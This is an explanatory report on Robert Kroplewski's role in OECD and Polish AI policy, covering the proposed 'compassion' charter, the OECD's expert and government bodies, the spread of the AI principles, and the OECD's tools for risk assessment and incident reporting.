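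By October 2023 he had also come to think that trustworthy AI was not enough. According to the rough live captions published by IGF, he said at the session in Kyoto that trust had become the main element of the international recommendations but that a gap remained. Policymakers had begun with control and supervision and moved on to stewardship, and he now wanted them to go further, to care and then to compassion. In 2021 he had interpreted "stewardship" as already including care. He again named dignity, well-being and the avoidance of harm as his guiding values.

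The idea came from a small group. Instytut Sobieskiego lists Kroplewski as head of the Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance (GAIA) and co-author of the CompassionAI project. A directory entry, Cohere+'s *Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance (GAIA)*, gives the Warsaw organisation's size as four to ten people. The session's page on the IGF site lists him as both a speaker for Poland's digital ministry and a moderator for the GAIA Foundation, so it is hard to tell in which capacity he made the proposal.

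The speakers did not settle what compassion would mean in a machine. David Hanson, who makes humanlike robots, defined it as the appreciation of life. He said current language models can act as if they care but do not actually care. Marko Grobelnik, Kroplewski's former colleague in the OECD expert group, thought developers could add a layer to existing systems to steer their decisions towards empathy and positive human values. He said language models had made this conceivable for the first time, because they imitate understanding of text well enough.

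Questions from the audience showed the difficulty. A Polish official asked whether it would be compassionate to use AI on the genetics of sheep to cure cancer in humans. Kroplewski replied that people should first work on their own compassion and that humans and the planet belong together, which does not answer the question. An OECD participant asked whether an AI system's compassion would be limited by that of the people rich enough to build it. Grobelnik said yes, for now, because fewer than ten places in the world could develop such systems.

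Kroplewski ended by calling for an "AI compassion bridge charter", to be written within a year, that would cover the gaps between existing recommendations. He was right that there is a gap between principles and practice, but another charter of values is an odd way to close it, since compassion is even less specific than the OECD principles about who must do what.

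## What did Kroplewski and the OECD do with the principles after 2019?

The OECD had started working on how to put the principles into practice long before Kroplewski called for a charter. In July 2019, two months after ministers adopted the Recommendation, its digital committee agreed to set up a network of experts to help governments and companies apply it. Kroplewski joined the network and later, according to his published biographies, helped to lead the body of government delegates that oversees the OECD's AI work. Meanwhile, he was working on Poland's national AI policy in Warsaw.

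### Experts advise, governments decide

The OECD Network of Experts on AI, or ONE AI, first met in Paris on 26–27 February 2020. Its members came from 30 countries, the European Commission, business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies (OECD, 2020). They divided their work into three parts: classifying AI systems, guidance on the five principles, and guidance on the recommendations to governments. On the second day the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, a public website with data on AI and a database of national policies.

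By April 2024 the network had over 400 experts in six groups. Under the OECD's terms of reference, members are unpaid, serve renewable one-year terms and usually meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. They aim for full consensus, but a majority can be enough. They cannot take official decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name, because governments hold those powers, at three levels.

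| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ONE AI, since 2020 | Experts from governments, companies, unions, universities and civil society | Advises and contributes to reports |
| Working Party on AI Governance, since 2022 | Mainly national officials responsible for AI policy | Directs the OECD's work on AI and proposes texts |
| Digital Policy Committee | Government delegates | Approves reports and draft Recommendations |
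| OECD Council | Ambassadors of the member countries and the European Commission | Adopts and revises Recommendations |

The Working Party discussed the new definition of an AI system from November 2022 to October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November 2023. In December the committee approved an explanatory memorandum that the Working Party had proposed.

The line between experts and governments is less sharp in practice than in the table. Each member country can nominate two experts to every ONE AI group, and according to the OECD, governments often choose the officials who run their national AI strategies. An official can therefore advise as an expert and then help direct the work as a delegate, as Kroplewski seems to have done.

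### Kroplewski's later posts at the OECD

The OECD lists Kroplewski as a government representative in ONE AI. It is unclear when he joined. The OECD's booklet of biographies for the first meeting has no entry for him or for anyone else from Poland, but it covers only about 20 of the network's 30 countries, so he may not have sent in a biography.

His best-documented work there was in a ONE AI group on national AI policies, which met online ten times between June 2020 and May 2021 and heard 24 case studies. In the foreword to the group's report, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata (2021) thank him and other experts for comments and for sharing and reviewing their countries' AI policies. They do not thank him for presenting. Hungary, Germany and Chile presented their strategies to the group, but Poland did not.

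In early 2022 the digital committee turned this group into the Working Party, so it is plausible that one of its members took a senior post in the new body. Kroplewski's speaker page on an OECD event site lists him as "Co-chair of WP AIGO OECD", while Instytut Sobieskiego lists him as vice-chairman for 2022–2023. The event apparently took place in December 2022, the date the OECD (2022) gives for one of its sessions. Both descriptions probably come from biographies he supplied, and web searches found no official list of the Working Party's bureau, the small group of delegates who steer it. Vice-chair is the more likely title, because OECD working parties usually have one chair and several vice-chairs. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, a later speaker page, lists Čorba, a Slovak official, as chair.

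If the dates are right, Kroplewski was vice-chair for much of the time the Working Party was discussing the new definition. No available source credits him with any of the new wording, and being vice-chair does not mean he proposed any of it.

Instytut Sobieskiego also calls him a "permanent" ONE AI expert, but the network's rules set one-year terms and usually tie membership to a person's job. The OECD's profile still describes him as the minister's representative, a post he left in 2024, so it does not show whether he is still a member. While in government, he also sat on expert bodies at the Council of Europe, UNESCO and NATO, and co-ordinated Poland's delegation to the Global Partnership on AI, an international research initiative founded by Canada and France.

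### Poland's AI policies

The Polish government published a draft AI policy for public consultation in August 2019, three months after the Recommendation. Its subtitle translates as "Trustworthy artificial intelligence, autonomy and competition". The government named twelve people who had worked on the draft under Kroplewski and Staniłko. Kroplewski's OECD speaker page describes him as "steward and co-author" of the policy the government later adopted. The 2019 memorandum on the drafting team supports this, so there is stronger evidence for his role in Polish policy than for his role in the OECD negotiations.

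The adopted policy is more specific than the OECD principles about who should do what. gov.pl's *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* has chapters on subjects such as education, international co-operation and the public sector. For each of these three, it names the partners who are to carry out the work and sets goals for 2023, 2027 and the longer term. It also defines AI in an annex.

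It is hard to tell how much of this came from the OECD. The version in Monitor Polski, the government's official journal, mentions the OECD as an organisation Poland belongs to. It lists several Polish strategies, the European Commission's co-ordinated plan on AI and the EU expert group's ethics guidelines among the documents whose goals the policy takes into account. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a review from November 2025, also traces the strategy to EU and national frameworks. The 2019 draft had borrowed its definition of AI from both expert groups. The OECD text was therefore one source among several, and the EU probably had more influence, as one would expect in a member state that has to apply EU law. Kroplewski belonged to both expert groups, which makes the OECD's influence even harder to separate from the EU's.

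The policy led to a working group that now has 350 experts in 14 subgroups. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the group builds Polish companies' knowledge of AI and considers regulation and the protection of human dignity, the value that Polish experts had put first in 2018. In November 2024 the government announced a fund of one billion zlotys (about 235 million euros) for AI and a council to guide policy across ministries.

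The draft policy to 2030 keeps trustworthy AI but gives it less prominence. Human-centred, trustworthy AI that improves people's quality of life is the last of five goals, after a co-ordinated AI sector, a population with better AI skills, a state that uses AI well, and wide adoption by business. In the version on gov.pl, the chapter on trustworthy AI covers law, ethics and privacy. A companion text, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2026), describes the policy as consistent with Poland's digitalisation strategy to 2035 and the EU's "digital decade" programme.

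The ministry may still care about trust as much as it did in 2019. The EU has since passed the AI Act, so Poland no longer has to set the rules in its own strategy. Kroplewski had left the ministry by the time the companion text appeared, and there is no evidence that he worked on the draft.

### How far the principles have spread

Forty-two governments signed the Recommendation in May 2019. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The four new Adherents were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. Colombia and Costa Rica had signed before they joined the OECD, so their membership did not add to the total.

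In June 2019, G20 leaders endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, led the G20 discussions and became chair of the OECD's digital committee that November. The endorsement extended the principles to China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which was an Adherent in December 2023. Some of these countries still took part in the OECD's work. A researcher from China's science ministry presented Chinese policy to the group on national AI policies, and two of the group's members came from Russia.

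The OECD's 2024 report to ministers contains the most detailed figures on what governments have done since. In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents had one and three more were working on one. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which Adherents and the EU had reported 850.

These figures show a great deal of activity, but it is less clear how much of it the principles caused. The number of countries reporting to the database has risen since 2020, so part of the growth reflects better reporting. The OECD also found that most national strategies have much in common with the principles, especially on research funding and skills. This is weak evidence of influence, since almost any government with an AI strategy would want to fund research and train people even without the Recommendation.

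Explicit borrowing is better evidence of the principles' influence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector. The US standards institute NIST used the OECD's method of classifying AI systems in its framework for managing risk. The OECD does not include Poland in its examples of countries whose strategies draw on the principles.

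In the questionnaire of winter 2023–24, some governments complained about the principles' breadth, but most respondents said the principles had helped them, for example as a basis for national policy or a common reference in talks with other countries. The report attributes these views to "most Adherents", but few Adherents may have replied. Only 17 respondents answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and the report gives just seven for the matching question about risks. The seven may be a misprint for 17, but even 17 would be well under half of the Adherents. The officials who replied were also judging a text that their own governments had signed.

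### Tools for applying the principles

Much of the OECD's work since 2020 has aimed to make the principles more specific. One of the first results was a framework for classifying AI systems, published in 2022. It describes a system along five dimensions: the people and environment it affects, the economic setting, the data, the model, and the task it performs. The framework reflects the idea that risk depends on how a system is used. A system that translates text and one that detects disease may rely on similar methods, but a mistake by the second can do far more harm.

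The next step was a procedure for assessing risk. Wyckoff (2022), in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, sets out five tasks to repeat at each stage of a system's lifecycle. A bank about to introduce a loan model would identify which principles and people are at stake, estimate the risks to them, reduce those risks, keep measuring the results, and have someone verify the work. Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science and technology, adds that many small risks to individuals can amount to a large one for society. At the bank, for example, a slight bias that nobody notices in a single refusal can shut thousands of people out of credit.

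The OECD also keeps an online catalogue of methods for making AI trustworthy. By April 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, it had over 700 entries, but only 34 dealt specifically with generative AI. Organisations contribute the entries, so the catalogue's size does not show how well the methods work.

More recent work has targeted both large developers and governments with less experience of AI policy. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* covers a June 2025 discussion of a toolkit that Costa Rica had initiated for implementing the principles. Officials from Costa Rica, Niger and Norway took part. Niger is not an OECD member, and its presence slightly weakens the complaint that poorer countries have no voice in this work, although the discussion was about applying the principles, not writing them. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann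 OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented its approach to AI governance at a summit in India in February 2026.

The OECD also lists three newer projects under the Working Party. The first is a voluntary G7 scheme in which developers of advanced AI report how they manage risks, which should make their practices easier to compare. The second is a set of indicators for comparing what AI can do with human abilities. The third is a common format for reporting AI incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm or might have.

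### Have AI systems become safer or fairer?

Incident reports come closest to showing whether the principles work, because they concern what AI systems do to people. The OECD already runs a monitor that collects incidents from the international press, but it acknowledges that many never become public. A rising count could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention, and a falling count would be just as hard to interpret.

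A better test would measure outcomes directly. For loans, researchers could compare how often banks wrongly refuse applicants from different groups, and how often people who challenge a refusal succeed, before and after a country introduces rules based on the principles. They would also need to make the same comparison in a similar country without such rules, since banks may improve their models for commercial reasons.

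The OECD's implementation reports are not designed to answer this question. The 2023 and 2024 editions both start from policies that governments have reported. In 2024 the OECD described arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies as "still rare", and called for closer monitoring of AI's effect on jobs. One government said in response to the OECD's questionnaire that the principles helped set out objectives, but that more work might be needed to assess how effective they are, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems.
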